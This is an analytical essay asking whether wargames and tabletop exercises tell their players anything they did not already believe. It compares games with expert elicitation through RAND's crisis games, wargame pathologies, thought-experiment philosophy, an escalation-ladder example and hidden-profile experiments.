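# Whether wargames tell their players anything they did not already believe

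## What would it mean for a wargame to tell its players something new?

A wargame is an exercise in which people in opposing roles make decisions, face the consequences and decide again. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) traces the modern form to Prussia in the 1820s, when an officer named von Reiswitz and his son wrote instructions for representing tactical manoeuvres as a *Kriegsspiel*, German for "wargame". Other armies copied the technique, and businesses, emergency services and universities now use it too. Some games are meant to train their players. Others, which NATO calls analytic wargames, are meant to inform a decision. A sponsor with a problem commissions the game and usually receives a report.

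A wargame's report normally contains findings, which are statements about the world and not only about what happened in the game. Critics hold that these findings are an expensive restatement of what the players already believed. Defenders hold that people who have to act against one another reach conclusions that none of them held beforehand. The same disagreement applies to games about advanced AI, where the players may already agree about the risks. Most of those games are tabletop exercises, which are discussion-based games run by a facilitator, usually over a few hours.

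### One crisis game, from briefing to report

In an invented case, a foreign ministry wants to know how a dispute over an island might develop. The island depends on imports that arrive through a single port. A larger neighbour claims the island and has begun stopping merchant ships for what it calls customs inspections, while a distant ally has promised to keep the port open. This background is called the scenario. Twelve players split into three teams, which play the neighbour, the ally, and the shipping companies with their insurers. Each team has its own room, a page of goals and a facilitator, who keeps time and explains the rules but should not steer anyone's choices.

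Each round stands for one week. The teams plan in secret and hand in their moves in writing. In the first round the ally orders warships to escort merchant vessels, the neighbour widens its inspection zone, and the shipping team waits. Somebody now has to work out what happens when an escort meets an inspection ship.

Deciding what follows from the players' moves is called adjudication. It can be rigid, with fixed rules determining the outcome, often through dice and tables of results, or free, with a person deciding. The Naval Postgraduate School describes an umpire who hears both sides' courses of action and decides which will prevail, drawing on historical precedent, experience, debate and his own judgement. Some methods mix the two. The UK Ministry of Defence lists a semi-rigid method, in which the adjudicator may overrule the result the rules give, and a consensual one, in which players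 and adjudicators decide the outcome together. Suppose the adjudicator in the island game is free to judge, and decides that the neighbour's ship fires a warning shot and a freighter turns back.

The teams read about the shot in a mock news bulletin and plan again, in a situation that none of them chose. In the second round, the insurers withdraw cover for the route and ships stop sailing, which leaves the port empty, although the neighbour wanted only slow pressure and the ally wanted to reassure the shippers. The teams spend the third round trying to reopen the port. Afterwards the players meet for a debriefing, which NATO calls a "hot-wash", and fill in an exit survey, where the quieter ones can make points that the louder ones talked over. Analysts who took notes in the rooms then write the report. Its main finding is that commercial insurers could close the port before any navy does.

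### Asking the same people

The ministry could have asked the twelve players what they thought without running the game. Collecting experts' judgements by a set procedure is called expert elicitation. *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (Morgan, 2014) covers judgements expressed as subjective probability distributions, where an expert says how likely each possible outcome is instead of naming one.

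The simplest procedure is a questionnaire. Each of the twelve, working alone, would say how likely traffic through the port is to halve within a month, and what might cause that. The Delphi technique is more elaborate. Mukherjee (2015) describes it as two or more rounds of structured questionnaires, with the organisers aggregating the answers after each round and feeding them back anonymously. If one respondent once worked in marine insurance and writes that cover would lapse after the first shot, the others can read this before the second round and revise their answers without knowing who wrote it. Mukherjee considers the weaker social pressure among respondents a major advantage over other group methods.

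A wargame can be hard to distinguish from a questioning session. The UK Ministry of Defence says that seminar games, a loosely structured type in which experts argue a situation through, elicit opinions and judgements. Selway (2025) distinguishes them from discussion because they include decisions and some adjudication of the consequences. Rubel (2006), in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, is stricter. He argues that if the data from an event consist only of what the participants said, it was not a wargame. He counts plans, decisions and the assessments of moves as game results. By that standard, the insurers' withdrawal in round two is a result of the island game, but an insurer's remark in the debriefing that cover "would obviously have lapsed" is only an opinion.

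### Where a finding comes from

Even a result in Rubel's sense may have been in somebody's mind before the game began. *Admitting what we know & knowing what that means* helps explain why. In it, Banks, the academic director of the Wargaming Network at King's College London, describes a game's outputs as resting on the interaction of an objective model, which is the game, with subjective models, which are the players' individual beliefs. The objective model consists of the map, the forces, the rules and the data. "Objective" is best read here as meaning that these are outside any player's head, not that they are right.

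On this account, a finding can come from the players' beliefs, the designers' rules and data, or the interaction between players. If the former insurer arrived convinced that cover would lapse and played accordingly, the finding is her own opinion. If the rules had required insurers to withdraw after any shot, the port would have closed because a designer wrote that rule. In the interaction between players, the ally ordered its escorts and the neighbour widened its zone, each without knowing of the other's move. The two ships met, a shot followed, and the insurers responded to a situation that neither government had wanted. Perhaps no player had foreseen that sequence and no rule had prescribed it.

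It is easy to mistake something a game's designers put into it for a discovery. Rubel gives a deliberately simplified example in which several littoral combat ships, a type of small warship, sink in each of two games. An analyst who combined the results might conclude that the type is vulnerable. But the second game was meant to study command, and its umpires had imposed the losses to give the players something to report and respond to. Rubel also describes a real game he observed, the US Naval War College's Global 2000. Its commanders won an overwhelming victory by acting fast, and the judgement afterwards was that speed of command, supported by networked computers, was a very good thing. They could act fast because a small cell of experts, playing the national leadership under pressure from the game's directors, had made quick and aggressive decisions. Rubel thought this so unrealistic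 that it invalidated the lesson, though speed may still be an advantage in war.

In free adjudication, the adjudicator's judgement replaces the rules, and that judgement is also a prior belief. The warning shot in the island game was the adjudicator's idea. If he had let the ships pass each other quietly, the insurers might have stayed. Rubel adds that umpires in freely assessed games sometimes start with the situation the sponsor needs next and reason backwards to what must have happened.

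The preprint *Might Wargaming be Another Instance Where "Anything You Can Do, AI Can Do Better"?* (2024), which attempts a theory of wargaming, treats games as immersive thought experiments in which people combine what they know with whatever mental models they can "deploy, or develop anew". Players who develop new models during play may come to believe something they did not believe before, whereas those who only deploy the models they brought are giving their existing opinions in another form. If players' beliefs do change, it is worth asking what caused the change.

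### New to whom, and is it true?

A wargame's finding can be new to one player though others in the room already believed it, or new to everyone in the room. The UK Ministry of Defence gives an example of the first kind. FMC Corporation, which made armoured vehicles, commissioned a game at the end of the Cold War to assess a merger with a division of General Dynamics. The FMC team could not strike a deal in the game and concluded that a different partner would suit the company better. The firm's forceful head objected and had the game replayed several times with different assumptions, but the outcome stayed the same. When he asked why nobody had told him the merger was such a dumb idea, an employee replied that it had been his idea, which suggests that some of his staff had already doubted the merger but had not said so.

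The head of the company hadn't realized that the merger was a bad plan, but judging by the reply, at least some of his staff had. He might have found out sooner from an anonymous questionnaire, though he might not have believed it. A game that persuades a stubborn executive may be worth its price even if it produces no new findings. According to the Ministry, the team concluded during the game that there was a better partner, so that idea may have been new to the group. But it isn't clear from the Ministry's account whether someone had thought of it earlier and kept quiet.

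A finding can also be new to the players without being true. Suppose the island game's rules had insurers withdraw after any shot, but real insurers would raise their premiums and continue coverage. The players would all leave believing something new and false. Suppose also that one player mentioned that the ally's parliament must vote before warships can sail, which is true and which everyone from the ally's foreign ministry already knew. The others would learn something useful, but they would not have needed a game to learn it. Rubel reports a real example of the second case. In a homeland security game, officials of a state emergency agency learned that they had to request federal help formally in a disaster and could not just expect it to arrive. This was true and useful, but it was a federal requirement that they could have learned from a memo.

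A single game is poor evidence of how likely an outcome is. The UK Ministry of Defence cautions that a wargame can show that an outcome is plausible but not that it is probable. "Insurers could close the port" is therefore a much safer finding than "insurers will close the port", and readers of game reports have reason to check which kind of claim a report makes.

We should ask whether a finding was new, whether it was true, and whether playing the game produced it. A yes to one question does not settle the others. For example, a player can learn something new and true from the briefing papers before the first move.

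### The asking baseline

Answering the third question requires a comparison with the asking baseline, which is what the same people would have said if they had been questioned carefully instead of playing. This is different from what they believed before the game, because careful questions make people think.

Suppose a shipping executive, asked casually before the game, puts the chance of the port closing without a naval blockade at 10 per cent. An interviewer then asks her to list everyone who has to agree before a ship can sail. She names the owner, the crew, the port and then the insurer, stops to think, and raises her estimate to 40 per cent. If she had played the game instead, her estimate would have risen to 45 per cent. She would have sincerely said in the exit survey that the game had changed her mind, and it would have, by 35 percentage points. But the interview alone would have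 produced 30 of those points, so playing the game added only five. If the true chance is 20 per cent, those five points moved her estimate further from the truth.

This is why players' reports of how much they learned cannot settle the dispute. Players can compare what they thought before and after the game, but they can't tell how much they would have learned from an interview instead. Games are also memorable. Peter Perla and Ed McGrady, two well-known writers on wargaming whom the UK Ministry of Defence quotes, say that games affect players in ways "more deeply remembered" than other techniques do. That is a good reason to use games in teaching, but a duller method may have taught the same lesson.

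The comparison has to be fair to both the game and the questionnaire. It must involve the same people, since giving the questionnaire to better experts would test the experts and not the method. The questionnaire must also be well designed. If it gives nobody an opening to mention insurers, the game will look good only because the questionnaire was poor. A defender of games can reasonably reply that questionnaires have this weakness because somebody has to know what to ask. The UK Ministry of Defence lists the discovery of factors and questions "not previously identified" among the benefits of wargaming. A critic can reply that a questionnaire can include open questions, such as "what might stop the ships from sailing?"

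A finding can therefore be new to the whole group and still fail to beat the baseline. Rubel mentions a joint game which revealed that none of the US military services had invested enough in suppressing enemy air defences to support an early airborne assault. Possibly no one in the room had combined these facts before. But if each service knew its own budget, someone could have reached the same result by asking the right questions and adding up the answers. Game organisers would have to work out how to estimate the baseline in practice, since the same people cannot both play and not play.

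### A strong claim and a weak one

The critics' position has a strong and a weak form. The strong form is that careful questioning of the same players would have brought out anything true that a game taught them, so games never beat the asking baseline. One well-documented exception would refute it. The weak form is that games seldom beat the baseline by enough to justify the cost.

The cost of a wargame includes more than the day of play. NATO advises at least one complete playtest and ideally two, a facilitator for every physically separate team, and one or two analysts per team. The game also takes the time of players, who should be qualified for their roles. Small games can be much cheaper, and elicitation is not free either. Morgan cautions in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* that it is no low-cost, low-effort alternative to serious research and analysis.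 The weak form therefore compares the costs of the two methods as well as their answers, and it is a claim about what usually happens. A celebrated game that uncovered something nobody could have been brought to say would refute the strong form but would be little evidence against the weak one, because it doesn't show how many other games reached the same answers a questionnaire would have.

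## Why do critics call wargames a costly way of asking experts?

Robert Levine made an early version of the critics' case in 1964, while working at the RAND Corporation, a California research institute that did much of its work for the US Air Force. RAND had done much of the pioneering work on crisis games, wargames in which small teams stand in for national leaders during an urgent confrontation between governments. *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007), a blog post, recounts how Levine and two colleagues, Thomas Schelling and William Jones, circulated drafts on the strengths and weaknesses of such games through the internal mail. Schelling defended the games, arguing that teams planning in secret from each other produce misunderstandings that nobody working alone could. Levine still found the issues relevant decades later and republished the exchange as Levine, Schelling and Jones (1991), *Crisis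 games 27 years later*.

Levine knew the games at first hand. *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises* (Averch and Lavin, 1964) describes three that RAND had recently run and lists him among the participants. Jones had designed the procedures. Each game was set in an invented European crisis of the late 1960s. A Blue team played the United States, a Red team the Soviet Union, and a Control team adjudicated and played nearly everyone else. Averch and Lavin favoured games but recorded in some detail where their own went wrong, so their memorandum is a good check on Levine's complaints.

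### Invented history and stand-in players

Levine called the scenario of a crisis game "ersatz history". To set an interesting crisis a few years ahead, a designer has to invent the events leading up to it, and the players then reason from that invented past. Levine also called the players "ersatz people", because they do not share the characteristics of the leaders they play. Levine thought these two problems together biased games enough to make them a poor source even of hypotheses, the modest benefit that defenders usually claim for them.

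Jones replied to the point about history that a designer could get a plausible scenario for three or four years ahead by starting from that day's newspapers and adding only future equipment. He expected the Arab-Israeli conflict and the quarrel between Greece and Turkey over Cyprus to still exist in 1970. He didn't claim that such scenarios were perfect guides to the weapons a country would need, only that he could "think of worse procedures", such as re-fighting the last war.

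He was right about both disputes without playing a game. They led to war in the Middle East in 1973 and a crisis over Cyprus in 1974. Taking a scenario from the newspapers answers the charge that the history is far-fetched, but it doesn't show that play adds anything to what a newspaper reader already thinks. Players are likely to arrive with settled opinions about a familiar dispute.

Better scenarios do not help with the problem of stand-in players either, and RAND's own games give Levine some support on this point. The Red teams tended to answer American moves tit for tat, and Averch and Lavin knew of no historical crisis in which the Soviet Union had persisted as much as Red did. They did not dismiss the result, because they thought a more confident Soviet leadership might behave that way in future. But a reader cannot tell whether the games revealed a real Soviet option or only showed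 how American analysts behave when they play Russians. Averch and Lavin suggested putting specialists on the Soviet Union in the Red team. That would probably help, but the specialists' moves would rest on their opinions, which RAND could have asked for directly.

### From plausible to probable

Levine also worried that acting out a scenario can make it feel more real than the ones players never explored, so that a plausible course of events starts to look probable. The twelve players in the invented island game spent three rounds with insurers closing the port and no time on a version in which the neighbour backs down after a week.

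Questionnaires have a similar effect, as defenders of wargames can point out, since a question about insurers also puts insurers in the respondent's mind. But a questionnaire can cover ten scenarios in the time a game takes to play one. Organisers can limit the problem by replaying a game from several starting points, but then they have to pay for several games.

Levine also worried about how people would read the reports. If a result is worded so that it could pass for a confirmed policy conclusion, he wrote, "there is a substantial chance that it will be so read."

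Defenders mostly agree with him about what the results are worth. Averch and Lavin called their own games "doubtful sources, of themselves, of conclusions on crisis phenomena" and hoped only to generate theories that other methods could test. Rubel describes the knowledge games produce as "indicative", meaning that at best it points to possibilities and potential causal links. An analyst who keeps to these limits will not overclaim, but she can't control what a sponsor does with her report. The limits also make a game's price harder to justify, because an expert can supply untested hypotheses in an interview.

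### Million-dollar games with obvious results

More than fifty years later, Compton (2019), a senior analyst and wargame specialist in the US Office of the Secretary of Defense, made a similar complaint in *The Obstacles on the Road to Better Analytical Wargaming*. He described million-dollar games that produced insights such as "Cyber will be very important in future warfights."

Compton blames much of this on what wargamers call a BOGSAT, short for "bunch of guys sitting around a table". Rubel defines it as insiders' slang for "nongames masquerading as games". The island game would have become one if the facilitator had described the crisis and invited the twelve players to talk it through. It would still have had experts, a scenario and a report, but nobody would have committed to a move and then had to deal with an opponent's response. An anonymous questionnaire might even be a better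 way to ask experts what they think.

According to Compton, people often leave wargames delighted and report that they "learned a great deal", but when pressed, they struggle to name one insight that most participants did not already have. He explains their enthusiasm by noting that several days with stimulating people who share your interests are enjoyable whether or not anyone learns anything.

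If Compton is right, players in many games come out with things that most of them believed when they walked in, before anyone had asked them anything. Those games fail a much easier test than improving on what experts would say if asked. His wording leaves room for a finding that was new to a few people in the room, as the trouble with the FMC merger was to the head of the firm.

Compton's account is an insider's testimony. He did not count how many games had obvious results, and he refers readers who want examples to the department's Wargame Repository, which most of them can't access. Nor did anyone record what the players believed beforehand. People who have absorbed a new idea often feel afterwards that they knew it all along, so a player who can't name a new insight may still have had one. Compton also had a stake in the argument, because he was recommending the work of teams his department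 had set up after growing frustrated with outside wargame providers.

He was not against wargames, though, and those teams are his alternative to the BOGSAT. They used rigid adjudication and as few outside participants as possible. A six-month study could involve up to five purpose-built games and 20 to 30 plays, while other analysts ran models to test the games' assumptions. Compton reports that the studies influenced operational plans and major purchases, and that "in some instances, some genuine innovation emerged."

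This method makes a game depend less on the opinions of whoever is invited and more on the designers, who write the rules. Thirty plays under the same mistaken rule will repeat the mistake thirty times, which is presumably why Compton wants the modellers to attack the assumptions. He may well be right that studies mixing games, models and subject specialists are better than a BOGSAT, but it is hard to tell which of the three produced the innovation, and so whether playing the game made the studies better.

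### How a game hands back what went into it

Compton complains about the results of wargames, but *Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004) examines how games produce them. It was written by wargame designers at the US Naval War College and at CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy. The paper defines a wargame pathology as the reason a game fails to meet objectives it could have met. It divides a game into ten elements, including its objectives, scenario, rules, participants, analysis and audience, and examines how each can go wrong. Somebody's existing belief can enter a game through several of these elements and later be reported as a finding.

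The most obvious reason is that a game's result can depend on who is invited to play. In the early 1950s, RAND's mathematicians and its social scientists both used political-military games to study nuclear weapons. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a history of these games, records that the mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons while the social scientists showed restraint. A sponsor who had seen only one group play would have drawn a confident and possibly wrong lesson about nuclear crises. The contrast suggests that the choice of players matters, but it doesn't prove it, because the two groups may also have run their games differently.

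The other team's moves do not always shake such beliefs during play, although defenders would expect them to. *Testing the Effects of Confidence- and Security-Building Measures in a Crisis* (Kahan, Lawrence and colleagues, 1987) describes two games about agreements meant to reduce the danger of misunderstanding between rival powers. The players tended to concentrate on their own beliefs and ignore evidence of what the other side intended. Jones, who had defended crisis games against Levine, co-wrote the study. Two games are not many, but they show that putting people in opposing roles does not guarantee that they learn from each other.

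The scenario can also determine a finding before play begins. Sponsors commission games about things that worry them, and designers often start with the crisis they want and work backwards to events that could have caused it. The Air Force sponsored Averch and Lavin's three games, which aimed in part to infer what military forces a crisis would require. All three were set in parts of Europe where the United States was at a distinct military disadvantage but had publicly promised to defend its interests. The games then "consistently suggested" that political leaders would badly want to expand local forces at short notice.

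Three games agreed, but they shared the assumption that produced the agreement, so their result was predictable and the second and third added little to the first. Averch and Lavin could answer that play also brought out more specific needs, such as improvised air defence and heavy equipment stored in advance at strategic locations. They argue that calculations matching weapons to a fixed list of targets miss some requirements that appear only as a crisis develops. That is a reasonable defence of games against static calculation, but a military planner asked to talk through the same crisis week by week might have produced much the same list of needs.

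Free adjudication is another way for beliefs to shape a game's results. In the last of the three games, Blue heard that an important third country had not replied to its diplomatic note, while Red heard that the same country was wavering in its loyalties. Red then told Control that it was willing to accept Blue's terms. Control, which was playing the third country, changed that country's behaviour so that the exercise could continue. Averch and Lavin admit that both teams' inferences were wrong "only because of CONTROL moves after the fact." They consider the intervention legitimate given their limited resources, though it made the game less realistic. But the later rounds partly reflect Control's wish to keep playing, which makes them weaker evidence of how crises escalate.

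Control had a visible reason for stepping in, but the effect is harder to notice when the adjudicators share the players' outlook. If everyone in the island game, including the adjudicator, came from the same ministry and believed that the neighbour always retreats when challenged, the adjudicator would rule that Blue's escorts succeeded. The players would find this natural, and nobody involved would have a reason to object when the report recorded the policy as a success.

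Finally, someone has to choose which events in a game go into the report. Weuve and colleagues discuss games meant to win support for a military doctrine, and they accept that this can be a realistic objective if the audience respects games and hasn't made up its mind. They call a game that meets such an objective "healthy", but warn that a healthy game can still have harmful side effects. Rubel adds that government bodies often hold games to get many different stakeholders to "buy into" a set of ideas. An analyst working on such a game has little reason to give much space in the report to moments when the doctrine failed.

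Rubel thinks people have little incentive to criticise a game in which an organisation has invested heavily, and that organisational politics too often determines whether a prominent game counts as a success. He warns that incompetent or dishonest organisers can sell sponsors "large, expensive, and apparently successful but worthless or misleading games".

One reply is that these are faults of particular games, and that better designers can avoid them. Weuve and colleagues wrote their paper to help designers do that, as a practical guide with questions to ask about each element. Rubel says that most games need not be fatally flawed, but that the field has no accepted criteria for telling which ones are. The list of pathologies doesn't show how common the faults are, because Weuve and colleagues drew it from their memories of failed games, and they say themselves that their approach is not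 strictly scientific. Removing every fault would still leave the critics' main question open, since even a well-made game may only reveal what its players would have told a good interviewer.

### "We war-game because we must"

Rubel defends wargames more generally, arguing that "we war-game because we must," since some problems leave no other choice. Borrowing from John Hanley, he sorts problems by how much about them is unknown. At one end are engineering problems, where the elements are known and someone can calculate the answer. In other problems, the answer is uncertain but the odds can be calculated, as when a navy hunting a submarine works out how likely it is to be in each stretch of ocean. Others depend on the independent choices of two or more opponents. At the far end, people understand too little about important parts of the problem to describe it in any of these ways, which Hanley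 calls structural indeterminacy. Rubel places much of warfare there, and argues that a loosely structured problem calls for a loosely structured tool.

Games are loosely structured and don't require anyone to have a formula. That is a good argument against replacing them with equations, but a weaker one against replacing them with interviews, which share both features. Rubel also makes a more specific claim, that games let players and observers see relationships in time, space and politics that they could not otherwise discern. If that is true, games are better than asking experts. But critics dispute this claim, and Rubel supports it with his experience of games rather than a comparison with interviews.

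### The price, and what the players take home

Averch and Lavin judged the cost of the games "moderate relative to alternative research techniques" and to the importance of the games' purpose. Three or four people spent most of two to four weeks preparing and controlling each game, or roughly 6 to 16 person-weeks of work. Another five to twelve people played in part-day sessions spread over two days to two weeks.

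Harvard Political Review's *Games Without Frontiers* puts the cost of Millennium Challenge 2002, a huge US military exercise, at $250 million, with two years of preparation and more than 13,500 personnel. Critics who quote such figures are describing an extreme case, and most of their complaint about money doesn't apply to a small game with in-house players.

However, the alternatives Averch and Lavin had in mind were historical research and scenario writing. They objected that historians and scenario writers look at a crisis from outside and never face its pressures or surprises. Their verdict on cost could be entirely correct, but they did not make the critics' comparison between a game and careful questioning of the same dozen people. Such questioning would have taken hours of each person's time rather than a week of mornings.

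Averch and Lavin's experience also suggests that organisers can't make a game much cheaper without making it more like a BOGSAT. The first of their three games, which was the cheapest and the closest to a BOGSAT, took only two afternoons and alternated team meetings with open discussion. The teams did not have time to agree on a plan, and each side heard the other's plans in the joint sessions, which affected what it then planned in secret. Averch and Lavin ran the next game over five mornings and the last over two weeks, and they were most satisfied with the last.

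Peter Perla and Ed McGrady defend games on different grounds. They trace the power of wargames to storytelling in a 2011 article in the *Naval War College Review*, which World Politics Review's *Over the Horizon* summarises. In a good game, players care whether they win or lose, so they decide more as they would in reality. On this view, a game changes its players, and much of that change never appears in the report. Someone who only reads that insurers might close the port may ignore it, but the official who watched it happen to her own plan will check the insurance next time. Compton's test would not detect this change, because she may have learned no new fact that she could name.

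This is plausible, and it may be the best reason to put decision-makers into games. It is less useful to a sponsor who wanted an answer, since the sponsor usually gets a report rather than the experience of playing. It also raises Levine's worry about scenarios that come to feel probable. If living through a story makes people take it seriously, it will do so whether the story is likely or just something Control improvised, and the players will be equally confident in both cases.

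A sponsor also cannot count on the experience of playing to change what people do. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency held a disaster game in July 2004, but the game does not seem to have helped the agency respond to Hurricane Katrina the following year.

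## How can a game reach a conclusion that none of its players held?

Players bring their beliefs to a wargame, and designers add rules and data. If nothing else goes in, it is hard to see how anything else could come out. Herbert Simon, an economist and computer scientist, addresses the same puzzle about computer simulation in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1996). He concludes that a simulation can tell us things we do not already know, even though he accepts the two usual objections, that a simulation is no better than its assumptions and that a computer does only what someone has programmed it to do.

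His more obvious reason is that people do not know everything their own beliefs imply. Meteorologists have equations for how air behaves locally, but nobody can tell whether it will rain next Thursday just by looking at them. A computer has to work out how a huge number of variables affect one another from a complicated starting point. The equations and starting measurements imply everything in the forecast, but the people who supplied them did not already know what it would be.

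Simon's subtler reason applies to systems whose parts we understand badly. We usually want to know about only a few features of such a system, so a simulation has to get right only what those features depend on. Likewise, a wargame about a blockade does not have to reproduce a prime minister's whole mind if the outcome depends mainly on how she answers a provocation. Simon also describes the early time-sharing systems, which let several people use one computer at once. Most predictions of how these systems would perform were badly wrong, and engineers improved the systems by building them and watching what happened. Simon allows that theory might have made those experiments unnecessary, but writes that in fact it did not.

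A particular simulation may still be redundant. Simon's example is the Moniac, a hydraulic machine that the economist A. W. Phillips built to imitate a national economy. It was useful for teaching, but Simon thought economists could readily learn the same things from simple equations. A critic could similarly argue that a questionnaire would readily provide the same information as most wargames.

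### Was the conclusion there all along?

Philosophers have a parallel dispute about thought experiments, in which a scientist imagines a situation and works out what would happen in it. *Might Wargaming be Another Instance Where "Anything You Can Do, AI Can Do Better"?* proposes that wargames are immersive thought experiments. If so, the dispute applies directly to them. The philosopher of science John Norton takes the position closest to the wargame critics'. In *Why Thought Experiments do not Transcend Empiricism*, he holds that thought experiments are ordinary arguments disguised in picturesque form. He argues that pure thought can only transform what we already know, so a thought experiment justifies its conclusion exactly as much as its underlying argument does.

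One of Norton's examples is a spinning disk that Einstein imagined in 1912. According to special relativity, a measuring rod shrinks in the direction of its motion, so rods laid along the disk's rim shrink, but rods laid from its centre to the rim do not. It takes more of the shortened rods to go round the rim, so the measured circumference is more than π times the diameter, and Euclidean geometry fails on the disk. Norton rewrites this as an argument with four premises and two conclusions, which does not require imagining anyone on the disk.

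Norton's critics think that thought experiments do more than he says, or that arguments do less. Brown, in *Why Thought Experiments Transcend Empiricism*, argues that some thought experiments give us knowledge of nature that does not rest on observation. *Norton and the Logic of Thought Experiments* (2016) objects that, by Norton's own empiricist standards, a thought experiment's logical form never gives it any deep justification. Stuart (2020), in *The material theory of induction and the epistemology of thought experiments*, finds a tension between Norton's account of thought experiments and his view that an inductive argument's subject matter is what ultimately justifies it.

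Even if Norton is right, his account doesn't support the sceptic about wargames, because a major discovery can follow from what the discoverer already believed. Einstein had published special relativity in 1905, and Euclid's geometry was two thousand years old. The failure of Euclid's geometry on a spinning disk followed from premises Einstein had held for about seven years, yet Norton places the thought experiment at a decisive moment in the discovery of general relativity. Norton also accepts that the plain argument may be harder to follow than the thought experiment it replaces.

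The premises in a wargame are spread over several people, so the players' combined beliefs may imply a finding that no single player's beliefs imply. A sceptic who says that the players' beliefs already implied the finding needs to show that a careful questioner would have collected the right premises from the right people and drawn the conclusion from them. This is much harder than showing that the premises existed.

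Norton's account does give sceptics a good reason to distrust a game's conclusion. He points out that thought experiments can contradict each other, as in his pair about a helicopter rotor. With a suitable blade design, doubling the rotor's radius and halving its speed leaves the lift unchanged. If we repeat this for ever, we end up with an infinitely large rotor that does not turn and still produces lift. But a motionless rotor produces no lift at any size, so if we start with one and keep doubling its radius, we end up with an infinitely large rotor that produces no lift. At least one of the arguments has a false premise or a faulty step, and Norton says that an account of thought experiments must be able to explain what went wrong. Sponsors should also ask what went wrong when two wargames on one crisis disagree, as the nuclear games of RAND's mathematicians and social scientists did.

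### Two rules that nobody put together

A crisis can be pictured as a ladder on which each step is more dangerous than the one below. Lytwyn, in *Understanding Future Conflict Escalation Dynamics with Analytic Gaming*, credits the best-known Cold War version to Herman Kahn. In an invented game, the ladder runs from 0 (peace) to 10 (all-out war). Two players, representing North and South, write down their moves at the same time in each round.

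Each player goes one step above the other's last position, but never higher than 7. Each expects the other to stop at 3.

Before the game, an interviewer asks North's player where the crisis will end. The player expects both sides to climb to 3 and South to stop there. He would then go to 4 and have no reason to go further, since he would be one step above South, so he answers 4. South's player also answers 4, but expects North to be the side that stops at 3.

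| Round | Each player's forecast for own side | Each player's forecast for the other side | What both sides do in play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| 7 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 8 | 4 | 3 | 7 |

Everything goes as expected for three rounds. In the fourth, each player moves to 4 and finds the other there too, so each goes to 5, and they keep climbing until both reach their limit at 7. Neither player changes his rule or makes a mistake in reasoning. Each knows his own rule but is wrong about the other's, and the result depends on both.

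The conclusion that the crisis would reach 7 was new to the group, and asking the most natural question would not have produced it. Both experts answered 4, so the average is also 4. A Delphi exercise that fed back only the numbers would probably have made them more confident, because each would have learned that the other side's expert agreed with him. Feeding back their reasons might have worked better, because South's player could have read that North expected him to stop at 3 and realised that North was wrong.

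A cleverer interviewer would ask each player what he would do if the other side stood at 1, at 2 and so on up the ladder, rather than ask for a forecast. With both sets of answers, she could work out on paper that the crisis ends at 7, which is how the table above was made. Conversable Economist's *Thomas Schelling a person cannot draw up a list of things* (2020), a blog post by an economics writer, similarly argues that using even a simple supply and demand model requires people to write down their assumptions and follow them through. People can therefore get some of the discipline of a game without playing one.

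However, the cleverer interview soon becomes impractical. The island game had three teams. If each had only four possible moves per round, there would be 64 possible situations after the first round and 4,096 after the second. To learn in advance how a team would act in the third round, the interviewer would have to ask it 4,096 questions. In a game, each team answers only the one that the earlier moves have made relevant. But the sponsor then sees only one path, and the other 4,095 remain unexplored.

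The interviewer could avoid that work by asking the neighbour's team for its first move, taking the answer to the ally's team, and returning with the reply. But she would then be running a wargame by correspondence. A critic who says that good questioning could match any game may mean this kind of questioning. If so, the remaining dispute is about how much of a wargame's apparatus is worth paying for.

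Rules of behaviour can also combine badly within one government. Averch and Lavin (1965), in *Dilemmas in the Politico-Military Conduct of Escalating Crises*, drew on hand-played games in which political and military sections had to work together. The sections had different responsibilities, views of events and styles of operating, and the military side's actions were sometimes inconsistent with the political side's decisions. The political leaders were also often poor at adapting their policies to the limits of military command. An interview with either section alone could easily miss such a mismatch. But people at RAND played the leaders, so the games are better evidence that the mismatch can arise than of how well real presidents would cope with it.

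### When the new result is false

The ladder game ends at 7 because both players were willing to go that far. Suppose that South's real government would stop at 3, as North's player expected. In a real crisis, both governments would climb to 3, North would go to 4, and the crisis would end there because South would stay at 3.

Both players forecast that correctly before the game. Afterward, they would tell the sponsor that they had learned something important about how crises get out of control, but their beliefs would be less accurate than before. The error arose because South's player was bolder than the government he represented. His sincerity and the care taken over the rest of the game do not correct it.

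If the two sides have different limits, the crisis ends one step above the lower limit, because the bolder side goes one step higher and the other side does not respond. With limits of 5 and 7 it ends at 6, and with limits of 3 and 7 it ends at 4. If the limits are equal, it ends at that limit. The outcome therefore depends mostly on the more cautious side, and a game that gets the bolder side's limit exactly right can still be badly wrong about where the crisis ends.

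The organisers' instructions also matter. In his 1961 article *Experimental Games and Bargaining Theory*, Schelling distinguishes between players who act as they believe a country would act and players who act as they believe it should. An official who thinks South should stand firm might climb to 7 when told to act as South should, but stop at 3 when told to act as South would. If a report doesn't record which instruction the players had, readers can't tell whether a surprising result is a forecast or a recommendation.

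### Facts scattered around the table

People can also miss a conclusion because each of them holds only some of the facts. Suppose that four players in the island game all know the same two reasons why the port would stay open, and each also knows one reason why it would close that no other player knows. If all the reasons are equally good, each player alone would expect the port to stay open, with two reasons against one, but together they have four reasons to expect it to close and only two to expect it to stay open. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, which *Shared Information Bias* describes as a task whose solution no member can detect from their own information before the discussion.

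The obvious remedy is to let the players talk to each other. Stasser and Titus (1985) tested this in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*. Students read about three invented candidates for student president and then chose one in groups of four. Candidate A was the best, with eight good points, four neutral and four bad. B and C each had four good points, eight neutral and four bad.

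In some groups, every member read the full profiles. In the others, each member saw all four of A's bad points but only two of his eight good ones, a different two for each person. In one version, they also saw all of B's good points but only one of his bad ones. The members of each of these groups had the full profiles between them, and the researchers had warned everyone that other members might have different information.

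A was chosen by 83 per cent of the 18 groups whose members had all read everything, but by only 18 per cent of the 38 groups in which the facts were divided among the members. Discussion tended to strengthen whatever people had believed at the start. In the version that favoured B, his support rose from 61 per cent before discussion to 75 per cent afterwards, while A's fell from 25 per cent to 20. Seven groups with divided facts chose A, but each happened to include at least two people who had preferred him from the start.

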